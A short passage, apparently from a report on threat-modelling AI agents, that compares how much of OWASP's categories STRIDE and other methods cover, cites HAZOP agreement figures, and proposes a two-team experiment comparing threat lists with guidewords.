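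In that trial, the STRIDE-based method covered 33% of OWASP's relevant categories, and each of the others covered 44%. On agreement between analysts, the Process Improvement Institute reports 80% overlap between paired HAZOP teams, but that figure comes from process plants. A similar experiment with agents would be fairly simple. Two teams could analyse the same design separately and compare results, ideally with one team using a threat list and the other guidewords. If both used the same list, they might agree closely and still miss every threat it omits.
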